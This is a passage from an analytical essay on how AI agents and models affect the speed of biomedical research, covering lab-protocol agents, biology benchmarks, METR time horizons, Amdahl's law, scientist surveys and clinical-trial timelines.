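*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, which turns a request in ordinary language into a protocol for a biology experiment and then into code for a laboratory robot. ProtoPilot stores the history of finished tasks, including users' feedback and experimental results, and keeps a library of skills, such as how to arrange samples on the robot's deck. It drafts new skills from experts' rules and earlier tasks, then tests and revises them.

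In the most demanding experiment, ProtoPilot planned how to assemble four stretches of DNA and insert them into bacteria. Each stretch needed a circular piece of DNA, called a vector, to carry it into the bacteria. The first attempt to copy the vector also produced a lot of unwanted DNA. ProtoPilot redesigned the primers used for copying, and the second attempt was clean.

The next failure came when the team spread the bacteria on plates with an antibiotic that should have killed any cell without the vector. Bacteria grew even on the control plate, where none should have survived, and the other plates were too overgrown to pick out single colonies. ProtoPilot attributed this to degraded antibiotic and too much liquid. Its revised protocol used freshly prepared plates and less liquid, and the control plate stayed empty. Of 96 colonies tested, 93 contained DNA of the right length. The team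 sequenced 48 of those and found 29 correct, including at least six for each of the four stretches.

These are sensible repairs, though an experienced technician would probably have thought of them too. Because ProtoPilot changed the plates and the amount of liquid together, the result doesn't show which change was necessary. Growth on the control plate suggests the problem was the antibiotic, so a stored rule to use less liquid might be useless on the next project.

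Both repairs also took place within a single project. Jiang and colleagues did not test ProtoPilot on a new assembly task both with and without its records. They compared it with other systems on 294 tasks, and 96.6 per cent of its robot programs passed a series of software checks, against 64.6 per cent for the next best system. But ProtoPilot's skill library started out with rules from human experts, and the systems differ in many other ways, so this gap does not show how much ProtoPilot learned from its own work. The team could test that by running the same tasks with the library as it was on the first day.

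There is better evidence that its skills carry over between machines. On 34 new tasks for each of four makes of robot, 85 to 91 per cent of its programs passed the checks. The pass rate for LabScript-AI, a competing system, ranged from 9 to 56 per cent.

### Training on measured results

Training on experimental results requires a large number of questions with measured answers. *PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from Tahoe-100M, a public data set on how drugs change gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Each question names a type of cell, a drug and a gene. A small language model must say whether the drug makes the gene more active, less active or neither, and explain its reasoning. A program then compares the answer with the measurement and rewards the model if it is right. The model also earns rewards for predicting how related groups of genes respond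 and for using the correct format. No expert has to grade the explanations, so the number of questions can grow with the data.

The team tested the model on five cell types left out of its training. However, the test could reuse drugs and genes from training, and the instructions could include the same gene's response to the same drug in another cell type. Copying that response would often give the right answer, so the fairest measure of learning is how much better the model does than copying.

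Wu and colleagues also report that training the model on experimental results improved its performance on tasks outside that training, including identifying which drug caused a given response, predicting the effect of two changes made at once, and choosing promising genes for a screen. These gains count fully as transfer, but the model had already produced correct answers in some of its attempts before this training, and the team attributes the improvement to choosing those answers more reliably. If so, a model that had never been trained on the relevant biology would gain much less, because it would have fewer correct answers to choose from. AssayFormer, which Edwards and colleagues trained on results from many older CRISPR screens, is a stronger example of transfer because it started with little knowledge of biology.

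A comparison from OpenAI comes close to the experienced-and-fresh design for a much larger model. The company trained GPT-5.5 further on life-science data to produce GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for both:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 44.1% | 53.3% |
| Linking changes in a protocol to the outcome | 55.8% | 63.2% |
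| Long genomics analyses | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| Finding errors in virology experiments | 53.7% | 51.2% |

The largest gains came on practical laboratory questions that are not online, so leakage is unlikely to explain them. The drop for published protocols is about one question out of 108. The drop in virology, which the additional training did not specifically cover, could be slight forgetting or chance.

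The gains also don't extend to every kind of biological prediction. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 correctly identified in 3.1 per cent of cases which of five very similar designed proteins binds its target, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes the training data only in general terms, so it is unclear how much of it was experimental results.

### Successive models on the same biology tests

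AI models have improved quickly at answering biology questions. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. On a set of hard questions about practical virology, the best score more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. The best scores also more than doubled on two parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from 2024. On one of those parts, which tests planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA, the best models outperformed human experts.

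Most of LAB-Bench was multiple-choice, and it often supplied the figure or DNA sequence the question was about. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a harder successor, *LABBench2*, with about 1,900 tasks. The model usually has to answer in its own words, and in many tasks it first has to find the right paper or database entry. Models from late 2025 scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. They could read a figure they were given but often failed to find it themselves, so part of their apparent expertise on LAB-Bench depended on the help built into that test.

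Laurent and colleagues did not report scores for human experts on the new tasks, so it is unknown whether human scores would have dropped as much. FutureHouse, which released LAB-Bench, had already warned that human baselines may stop being meaningful on harder tests. A biologist who is expert in one task may be a beginner at the next, so a group of such people may have a low average score that an AI can easily beat.

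BixBench, the set of data-analysis problems on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 17 per cent, provides a more recent series of scores. According to a chart caption in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 61.1 per cent, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 69.8 and GPT-5.4 (early 2026) 73.2. GPT-Rosalind, an earlier life-science model than the one in the table, scored 75.1. (The article's text gives 72.8 per cent for GPT-5, but the caption lists that figure for Grok 4.2.) The scores have no human baseline, and the rise from 17 per cent may reflect better tools and different test settings as well as better models.

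Newer models do not always outperform older ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six of LABBench2's 11 tasks. The largest gain was on the task of designing DNA cloning experiments, which has only 14 questions, so each is worth about seven percentage points. In tests of finding errors in published protocols, OpenAI reported 43.8 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, compared with 54 per cent for experts. The later GPT-5.5 scored 37.3 per cent. On LAB-Bench's questions about DNA and protein sequences, Jiang and colleagues list 85.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 73.7 per cent for its successor, Opus 4.6. Differences in test settings could explain either decline, but a laboratory that relies on one of these skills should still test a new model before switching.

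Leakage can also inflate the apparent progress between generations, because each model is trained on papers published after its predecessor was trained. *AssayBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the results of published genetic screens, found that they did much better on screens from widely cited papers. Its developers plan to add new screens every quarter. Models also have plenty of room to improve on broader tests. On *LifeSciBench*, a set of about 750 realistic tasks with expert-written marking schemes, the best model passed 36.1 per cent, and 171 tasks were not passed by any model.

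### METR's time horizon

A score out of 100 can't keep rising once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR's time horizon avoids this limit by rating models on the length of the tasks they can complete. METR first times skilled people on tasks that take them from seconds to many hours. It then has a model attempt each task and fits a curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

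If the horizon doubles every D days, then a horizon of h₀ today will be

h = h₀ · 2^(t/D)

after t days. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put D at 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. METR revised its calculations in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, or about a third of one doubling. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

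A time horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 275 hours in a year if it doubled every 89 days, but to about 58 hours if it doubled every 196 days. METR cannot currently check which rate is closer, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, including the longest, METR cannot tell at what task length its success rate would fall to 50 per cent. The last measured value for a strong model is therefore a lower bound, and a graph may appear to level off there only because METR has run out of long tasks.

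METR's tasks come mostly from software, where a program can check the result within seconds and developers can generate any number of practice problems. Biology has few such tasks outside data analysis. The horizon also counts only the time people spend working. An experiment with four hours of work and three weeks of cell growth would count as a four-hour task, although a wrong decision on the first day would waste three weeks. A biologist who makes a mistake may also have used up the sample, whereas a programmer can undo the mistake and run the program again. If each of ten steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a failure can't be repaired, the whole experiment succeeds only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

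Measuring a time horizon for biology would require timing biologists on tasks of very different lengths. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out laboratory work, vague goals and projects that take days or weeks of repeated attempts. Without such timings, nobody can calculate a crossing date for biological research from the software trend.

### How people pass on what they know

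Human researchers carry much of what they learn from one project to the next, but each new researcher has to start from the beginning. In the United States, a biomedical scientist typically spends five or six years on a doctorate and several more in junior research posts before running a laboratory. Much of this time is spent learning skills that older colleagues already have and teach again to each newcomer.

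The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that every discovery adds to what the next generation must learn before it can contribute something new. People can respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly, but specialists need larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge. In data on inventors, Jones found that over time they were older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Longer training shortens a career, and larger teams spend more time coordinating.

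AI could relieve part of this burden, since a model can absorb the literature of many fields in one round of training. But people need this knowledge to judge results as well as to produce them. If researchers have to check an AI's conclusions about a field they never studied, they still have to learn something about it.

### What one copy learns, all copies can have

Training a second scientist takes about as long as training the first, but copying a trained AI model takes minutes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made this comparison in interviews. If 1,000 copies of a model each work on a different project and developers combine what they learned, every copy can start its next project with experience that a person would need many lifetimes to gain. More copies also provide more projects to learn from, so by this argument AI could improve far faster than people even if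 each copy learned slowly from its own work.

Notes from past experiments can already help many models at once. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used 2,653 records of past experiments in AI development to help language models predict which changes would work best in new ones. It scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for guessing. Across five areas of research, knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same area raised the average score from 0.506 to 0.774 without any retraining. Among 13 models, the weakest with this knowledge scored 0.638, slightly higher than the strongest without it, at 0.621. Having this knowledge therefore mattered more than the choice of model, at least in a field where computers run the experiments and record every setting.

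Laboratories and drug companies may not want to share what an AI learns from their biology research. In the dispute over the enzyme system, Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' input. That policy protects unpublished research, but it also prevents copies of Claude in different laboratories from learning from each other. A drug company might let its own copies share what they learn, but it would be unlikely to want its competitors' copies to have that information.

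Copies of an AI system also share its mistakes. Even different language models tended to make the same mistakes in the theory-building comparison. If a wrong lesson spreads to 1,000 copies, they may all avoid the same promising experiment, leaving no independent group to try it.

Some laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people can't fully explain how they do it. A technician may notice that cells look unhealthy before any instrument detects a problem, or know how hard to shake a tube. If nobody records such things, no copy can learn them. For OpenAI's test on unpublished protocols, scientists wrote questions from procedures they had used themselves, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answered about half correctly. The result suggests that part of this knowledge can be put into words. LabEvolver's notes on pouring and measuring show that a robot's practical experience is easy to store. But a robot can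 only record what its sensors detect, and settings that work on one machine may fail on another.

Sparse data are a more general obstacle. Stanford HAI contrasts the abundance of DNA sequences, with 9.3 trillion DNA letters in one training set alone, with the shortage of measurements of how living things respond when researchers change something. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026), which studies how to steer cells and tiny living machines with written instructions, notes that every example requires an experiment. The paper reuses archives that laboratories collected for other purposes, which helps where the old records include the right details. Even Tahoe-100M, with 100 million measured cells, covers only about 50 cancer cell lines, so it provides far fewer than 100 million independent examples.

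How quickly copies can learn also depends on how soon results arrive. An aptamer test that takes ten days allows up to 36 rounds a year, and developers could pass on the lessons of each round to every copy. The mouse experiments in the liver project take 60 weeks, during which the laboratory will probably replace its AI model several times. With enough money and mice, 1,000 copies could each run a different mouse experiment at once, but they would all wait 60 weeks for the first result.

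## Elapsed time and the stages that AI does not shorten

Amdahl's law, introduced earlier with the liver project, gives the limit on how much sooner a project can finish when AI shortens only some of its stages. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a calculation that the processors can share.

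### The ceiling on a project's speed-up

Suppose a project takes time T, and AI makes the stages that fill a share f of that time s times as fast. Those stages used to take f·T and now take f·T/s, while the rest still takes (1 − f)·T. The speed-up is the old total divided by the new one:

speed-up = T / ((1 − f)·T + f·T/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f) but never exceeds it.

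In Blekhman's example, reading and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time, and AI does both 100 times as fast. The project then takes 0.95 + 0.05/100 = 0.9505 of its original time, so a one-year project would finish 18 days early. Doing both instantly would save only about four more hours.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
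|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If AI does the work that takes up half of a project's time, and does it ten times as fast, the whole project runs 1.82 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times as fast raises this only to 1.98, whereas extending the original AI to 90 per cent of the project raises it to 5.3. For the whole project to run more than ten times as fast, AI has to shorten stages that take up more than 90 per cent of its original time.

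The 5 per cent is an assumption. Reading and analysis take up 6 per cent of the liver project, but that project's figures are also invented. A group that searches existing genetic data for causes of disease has no mice to wait for, and may spend more than half of its time at the computer.

### The delays on Blekhman's list

Blekhman divides the delays in biomedical research into physical, institutional and human ones. The physical delays include growing cells, shipping samples, waiting for chemicals and queuing for shared instruments. Some mice bred to develop a disease give no useful result until they are old. Many experiments fail, and researchers have to adjust the method and start again.

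Some of the delays are institutional. Committees have to approve work on people, animals and dangerous microbes. University lawyers negotiate agreements before one laboratory can send data or materials to another, and access to protected genetic data requires separate approval. The human delays include the years it takes to train a scientist or recruit enough volunteers for a study. Hiring is slow, foreign trainees wait for visas, and journals now need months to find reviewers.

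Blekhman's claim that AI improves almost none of this may be slightly too strong for institutional delays, since part of the work is paperwork that language models can draft. But drafting an application faster doesn't help much if the committee meets once a month.

He therefore wants institutions to move faster, and suggests that funders could decide within four weeks and journals could review and publish within two. In the liver project, funding and approvals take 60 weeks and publication takes 38. His timelines would shorten the project from 200 weeks to 108, a speed-up of 1.85 times without any AI. AI would also become more useful, because the 12 weeks of reading and analysis would then make up 11 per cent of the project instead of 6. If AI cut those 12 weeks to almost nothing, the project would take about 96 weeks.

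Blekhman compares the use of AI in science to the spread of computers. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the effects of computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers. Blekhman expects science to follow the same course, or a worse one. The comparison supports his claim that AI's benefits will be late, but it can't show how late, because universities and funders reorganise at a different pace from companies.

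### Stages that disappear or overlap

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of stages, each starting when the one before it ends, but neither assumption fits research very well.

AI might make a stage unnecessary. If a computer model predicted a drug's effects on the liver reliably enough for the group to skip the tests in mice, the project would take 128 weeks instead of 188, and the speed-up would rise from 1.06 to 1.56. This example is hypothetical, but the formula leaves out the possibility. AI can also add a stage. If experts need four weeks to check the agent's reading and analysis before the experiments can go ahead, the project loses a third of the 12 weeks it saved.

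Stages can also overlap. Suppose breeding takes the first 20 of the 60 weeks of mouse experiments. If the group breeds the mice while the cell experiments are still running, it saves 20 weeks, more than it saves with the agent, but it wastes the mice if the cell results are disappointing. Overlap can also reduce the benefit of AI. If a technician analyses each batch of data while the next batch is still growing, the analysis adds little to the total time, so speeding it up saves little.

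Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, note that scientists often return to an earlier stage of research, for example when they realise while designing an experiment that they have asked the wrong question. Each return can mean repeating slow stages, so an AI that prevents such a mistake can save much more time than people would have spent on the thinking it replaces.

### Fewer failed experiments

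A third assumption, that better thinking leaves the number of experiments unchanged, matters more in biomedicine. In a hypothetical 100-week project, reading takes 5 weeks, experiments take 60 and everything else takes 35. The experiments run in five 12-week rounds, and only the fifth succeeds.

| What the AI does | Reading | Experiments | Everything else | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
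| Nothing | 5 | 60 | 35 | 100 | 1 |
| Reads 100 times as fast | 0.05 | 60 | 35 | about 95 | 1.05 |
| Prevents two of the four failures | 5 | 36 | 35 | 76 | 1.32 |
| Does both | 0.05 | 36 | 35 | about 71 | 1.41 |
| Reads 100 times as fast and prevents all four failures | 0.05 | 12 | 35 | about 47 | 2.13 |

Blekhman's arithmetic is correct for the second row. But if the AI's reading also helps the group avoid two bad experiments, most of the benefit comes in a stage where the AI did no work. Multiplying the time spent on reading by the speed-up in reading would leave out that benefit.

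There is little evidence on how many failures AI prevents. Language models chose better than random in tests on old CRISPR screens, but specialists don't choose at random either. The liver study did include a specialist, but it tested only five drugs. Some failures, such as contaminated cells or a broken machine, have nothing to do with the choice of experiment. Others teach the group something it needs to know for later rounds, and an AI that could not have known it beforehand would have failed in the same way.

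### Delay and throughput

Delay is a project's elapsed time, and throughput is the number of projects finished per year. If a laboratory keeps a steady number of projects going, the two are related by

throughput = projects in progress / delay

A laboratory running eight 200-week projects at once finishes one every 25 weeks on average, or about two a year. If AI frees enough staff time to run 16 projects at once, the laboratory finishes about four a year, but each project still takes 200 weeks. The waiting times on Blekhman's list affect delay more than throughput, because a group can work on something else while it waits for mice to grow old.

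Some optimists base their case on throughput. *A golden age of science is coming*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that the supply of trained human brains has limited science until now, and that AI removes this limit because companies can run as many agents as they have computers for. Even if large groups of agents can't solve a single problem much faster, they can work on many problems at once.

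This works well for research that agents can do entirely on computers. In other research, the stage with the smallest capacity limits throughput. A laboratory with room for ten mouse studies a year completes ten, whether its agents propose 20 or 2,000. Faster thinking can then make delays longer, because it adds ideas to the queue. If the agents propose 40 studies a year, the backlog grows by 30 a year, and after two years a new idea has 60 ahead of it and must wait six years.

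A sensible laboratory would test its most promising ideas first. Suppose eight of the 40 ideas are right. Ten chosen at random would include two right ones on average, ten chosen with a ranking that doubles the hit rate would include four, and ten chosen with a perfect ranking would include all eight. Once the laboratory is full, extra ideas are useful only if someone can tell which ones are good. A reader who commented on Blekhman's essay suggested checking the ranking by testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones. If the low-ranked candidates do equally well over many screens, the ranking is worthless.

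Parallel work can also shorten the delay for a single question. If each candidate drug has a 20 per cent chance of working and a test takes 12 weeks, testing one drug after another takes five rounds on average, or 60 weeks. If the group tests five drugs at a time, the chance that at least one works in each round is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and the average wait falls to about 18 weeks. However, the group then tests an average of 7.4 drugs instead of five. The calculation assumes that the drugs fail independently, but five drugs that an AI chose because of the same mistaken theory would probably all fail.

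Parallel testing does not remove the wait when the next experiment depends on the last result. GPT-5's project with Ginkgo, for example, took six months even though each round included thousands of reactions.

### Where scientists say the bottleneck is

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The respondents estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spend on more research. If a 40-hour week of work now takes 33 hours, the speed-up in labour hours is about 1.2. That is far below the ratios of several hundred that developers report for single tasks, because most of a scientist's week consists of other tasks.

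About 44 per cent of respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. For 41 per cent, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, citing an interview with Codreanu, that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint. For at least about a fifth of respondents, the bottleneck must therefore have moved to another later stage, perhaps checking or publication.

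Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that almost nine in ten scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. By the scientists' own estimates, checking reduces the benefit but usually doesn't cancel it. The share is highest in health and the life sciences, where checking a prediction can mean running an experiment.

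*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the gap between fast generation and slow expert evaluation "temporal asymmetry". It argues that agreement between AI models is not independent verification, which would limit how far a laboratory could close the gap by having a second AI check the first. This fits the earlier finding that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

The survey's organisers recruited the scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented, and only 7 per cent of the respondents said they rarely or never used AI. Heavy users are also the most likely to have more hypotheses than they can test, so the 41 per cent figure may be too high for scientists in general. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether backlogs grew because AI produced more ideas or because laboratories could afford fewer experiments, and Blekhman mentions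 severe cuts to the US government's budget for medical research. Codreanu told Gamble that the team did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, and leaving weak ones untested does science little harm.

Records of what scientists do with AI avoid some of the problems of self-reporting. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science, so they used the chatbot mostly for desk work. Of the scientists who answered the study's survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them complete tasks faster. But completing tasks faster won't speed up discovery if those tasks are not the bottleneck. The scientists had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for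 researchers, so they were probably more optimistic about AI than most scientists. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, conducted the study.

*New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI's value* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a poll of people in the drug industry that the Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences non-profit, conducted at its own conference in London. Only 1 per cent of respondents reported that AI had value in the wet lab, while 54 per cent said that teams preparing regulatory documents benefited most, 21 per cent named research analysis, and 13 per cent saw value in automating scientific workflows and experiments.

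These percentages suggest that respondents had to choose one answer. If so, only 1 per cent saw the wet lab as the main beneficiary, but many more may think AI is of some use there. The 13 per cent who named automated workflows and experiments may also have had laboratory work in mind. The Alliance did not say how many people took part, and Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, sponsored the poll. The most useful finding may be that 69 per cent of organisations had no way of measuring whether AI reduced costs or timelines, so most respondents were giving impressions.

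Rock-Torcivia also mentions a project in which GPT-5 reportedly made molecular cloning, the copying of DNA in bacteria, 79 times as efficient. This shows that AI can improve laboratory work itself, but it doesn't make the work 79 times as fast, because the bacteria still need a night to grow even if the same amount of DNA produces many more usable copies.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Google DeepMind agrees with much of Blekhman's diagnosis, even though it has an interest in presenting its hypothesis generator as a way to speed up science. It says that agents have made ideas abundant and fairly cheap to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive, and that the gap between the two is widening in most disciplines. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. Automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive to build, and can't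 make cells grow faster. James Zou of Stanford University, who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automation so far is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that animal work is much harder to automate.

The company is also asking governments to pay for more laboratories and is investing in automated ones itself, so it has a stake in its account being believed. But it has spent some of its own money on easing the bottleneck. It has built a wet lab inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it funds outside scientists to test hypotheses that they develop with its agents.

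A case from cancer research shows that AI can propose ideas a laboratory is not able to test. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which draws on a feature in *Nature*, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken their intended target, protein clusters, for the drug itself. Overnight, it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. The remaining idea was to glue the clusters together instead of dissolving them, and her laboratory had never considered anything like it.

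Some weeks later, Pertl repeated the request with the time and budget limits of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. The first answer may still be right, and a larger laboratory could test it. But getting an idea overnight saved Pertl no time, because she could not complete the experiments. Developers could make such systems more useful by having users state their available time and equipment at the start.

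### A laboratory rebuilt around the wait

Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, has tried to shorten the laboratory stages. According to Blekhman, the company announced in 2026 that it could go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data within 24 hours. The six parts of its platform cover drug design, computing infrastructure, rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, tests on cells and tests on mice. Capable keeps its own mice, obtains approval for its procedures in advance and has vets and animal researchers on standby. It is also hiring engineers to connect robots to the process.

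Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. His source is the company's announcement on the social network X, which is publicity rather than a controlled comparison. The 24 hours cover one cycle of design and testing. That is too short to study a disease that takes months to develop in a mouse, and the figure doesn't measure how good the drugs are.

AI may matter more in a laboratory like this than Blekhman allows. Suppose people need five days to design a set of molecules and an ordinary laboratory needs 30 days to make and test them. An AI that designs them in minutes shortens the cycle from 35 days to 30, a speed-up of 1.17. If the laboratory needs only one day, the same AI shortens the cycle from six days to one, a speed-up of six. Fast design is of little use without the rebuilt laboratory, which would itself be much less valuable without fast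 design, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to either one alone.

### Multiplying stages instead of adding them

Amdahl's law adds up the times of the stages. Agrawal and colleagues, who are economists, multiply their productivities instead. Their model describes a team that looks for a successful design, such as a molecule that binds to a faulty protein. It uses four quantities:

- α is the probability that the team comes up with a research question in a given period.
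- β measures how easily it finds an idea for answering the question by combining existing ideas. With A existing ideas, the probability of finding one is about β·A.
- γ is the chance that a test of a candidate design succeeds.
- δ is the number of tests a scientist can do in the period.

The expected output is

successful designs per scientist = α · (β·A) · γ · δ

Suppose that in a given month the team has a 50 per cent chance of finding a question and then a 20 per cent chance of finding an idea. One test in 100 succeeds, and each scientist can do ten tests a month. The output is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.01, or one successful design per 100 months of a scientist's work. Dividing output by A gives α·β·γ·δ, which Agrawal and colleagues call scientific productivity.

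AI could have its largest effect on γ, the chance that a test succeeds. If only one of a million possible molecules works and the team picks at random, each test has a one-in-a-million chance. A model trained on molecules that bind to similar proteins can help the team choose likelier candidates. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the expected number of tests, 1/γ, from 100 to 50. Agrawal and colleagues cite three conditions, proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for problems on which AI can do this. The problem must have too many combinations to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train on.

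Multiplying factors together can give a very different forecast from adding up the time each stage takes, even for the same improvements. Doubling any one factor doubles the product, but doubling the speed of one stage saves only half of that stage's time. Suppose a team spends 10 weeks finding a question and an idea, 50 testing candidates and 40 on approvals and publication, for a total of 100 weeks.

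| Improvement, each added to the ones above | Speed-up if the gains multiply | Weeks in total | Speed-up if the times add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests succeed five times as often | 5 | 60 | 1.67 |
| The team does twice as many tests a week | 10 | 55 | 1.82 |
| The team finds questions and ideas twice as fast | 20 | 50 | 2 |

The product doesn't include the fixed 40 weeks, so they don't limit its growth as each stage improves. But a probability can't exceed 1, so a team that already finds a question in half of all months can at most double α. The team has more room to improve γ because most candidates fail.

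The model also assumes that the team always has enough scientists to run every test it needs, so a backlog of untested ideas can't build up. In the Google and MIT survey, however, 41 per cent of the scientists reported a growing backlog. If laboratory capacity is fixed and already full, doubling α or β only adds to the backlog. Raising γ still helps, because more of the tests the laboratory can run will succeed. Agrawal and colleagues offer the product as a framework and do not estimate how much AI has changed any of its factors. They acknowledge that a weak stage can hold back the whole process, and note that the economists Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion for the wider economy.

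The product measures output per scientist, so it suits a research director who wants more successful designs from the same budget and can move staff to where they are needed. The sum measures the wait for one particular result. In the table, better candidates make tests five times as productive and save 40 weeks. Approvals and publication then take up two-thirds of the remaining time. For a new drug, the sum would also include years of clinical trials. Finding the molecule sooner lets those trials start sooner but doesn't shorten them.

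## From a laboratory finding to an approved treatment

A drug that works in cells or mice has to get through three phases of clinical trials before a regulator will consider approving it. Ripasudil, Robin's candidate for macular degeneration, has been tested for that disease only in cells in dishes. AI can bring treatments to patients sooner by shortening the work before the trials, or by choosing candidates that fail less often during them. AI companies have a fairly good record of shortening the work before trials, but there is little evidence so far that their drugs fail less often.

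### Why trials take years

Phase I looks for a safe dose, Phase II for signs that the drug works, and Phase III for proof that it does. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a website that follows AI-related drugs through trials, quotes the FDA's figures for each phase. The table shows them alongside the RAPS averages given earlier and the pass rates that BIO found for drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

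| Stage | Length of one trial (FDA) | Average time in the stage (RAPS) | Pass rate (FDA) | Pass rate (BIO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Several months | 2.3 years | about 70% | 52% |
| Phase II | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years | about 33% | 29% |
| Phase III | 1–4 years | 3.3 years | 25–30% | 58% |
| FDA review | – | 1.3 years | – | 91% |

A phase lasts longer than a single trial because companies often run several trials in it and spend months between them analysing results, raising money and signing up hospitals. The two pass rates for Phase III differ widely. The calculations below use BIO's rates because BIO counted actual development programmes.

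A trial lasts as long as it takes to recruit the patients and then treat the last one. Generate Biomedicines is testing GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, in two Phase III trials of 786 people each. The first patient received it around the start of 2026, and the company expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028. To join, patients must have the right form of the disease, live near a participating hospital and accept that they may get a placebo.

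The length of treatment in a trial depends on how quickly the disease responds. Psoriasis, a skin disease, can clear up within 16 weeks, so a trial can measure the effect then. Lung scarring gets worse over years, and a trial may need 52 weeks of treatment to show whether a drug slows it.

### Candidates needed per approval

If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of drugs that pass each phase, and p₄ is the share that pass the final review, then

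candidates per approval = 1 / (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)

At BIO's success rates, about 12.6 candidates enter Phase I for every approved drug (1 / (0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91)). If AI doubled the Phase II success rate, that number would fall by half.

| Candidates per approval that enter | Phase II success of 29% | Phase II success of 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Phase II | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Phase III | 1.9 | 1.9 |
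| FDA review | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A company that can afford to test 13 candidates would then get about two approved drugs instead of one. Trials would not get shorter, and a successful drug would still take an average of 10.5 years to get from Phase I to approval. The number of Phase III programmes per approval would also stay the same, because the failures that AI prevents would have happened before Phase III.

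Raising only the Phase I success rate saves less. If it rose from 52 to 87.5 per cent, each approval would take 7.5 candidates instead of 12.6, but the number entering Phase II would stay at 6.5.

AI has done more to shorten the work before trials. In a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) analysis of 20 AI-focused companies, cited by ITIF, 5 of 15 AI-assisted candidates reached trials in under four years, compared with a historical average of five to six. In 2023, BCG and the Wellcome Trust projected that AI could cut the time and cost of pre-trial work by 25 to 50 per cent. If that work takes 5.5 years and trials and review still take another 10.5, the total would fall from 16 years to between 13.3 and 14.6. By Amdahl's law, the whole process would be only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

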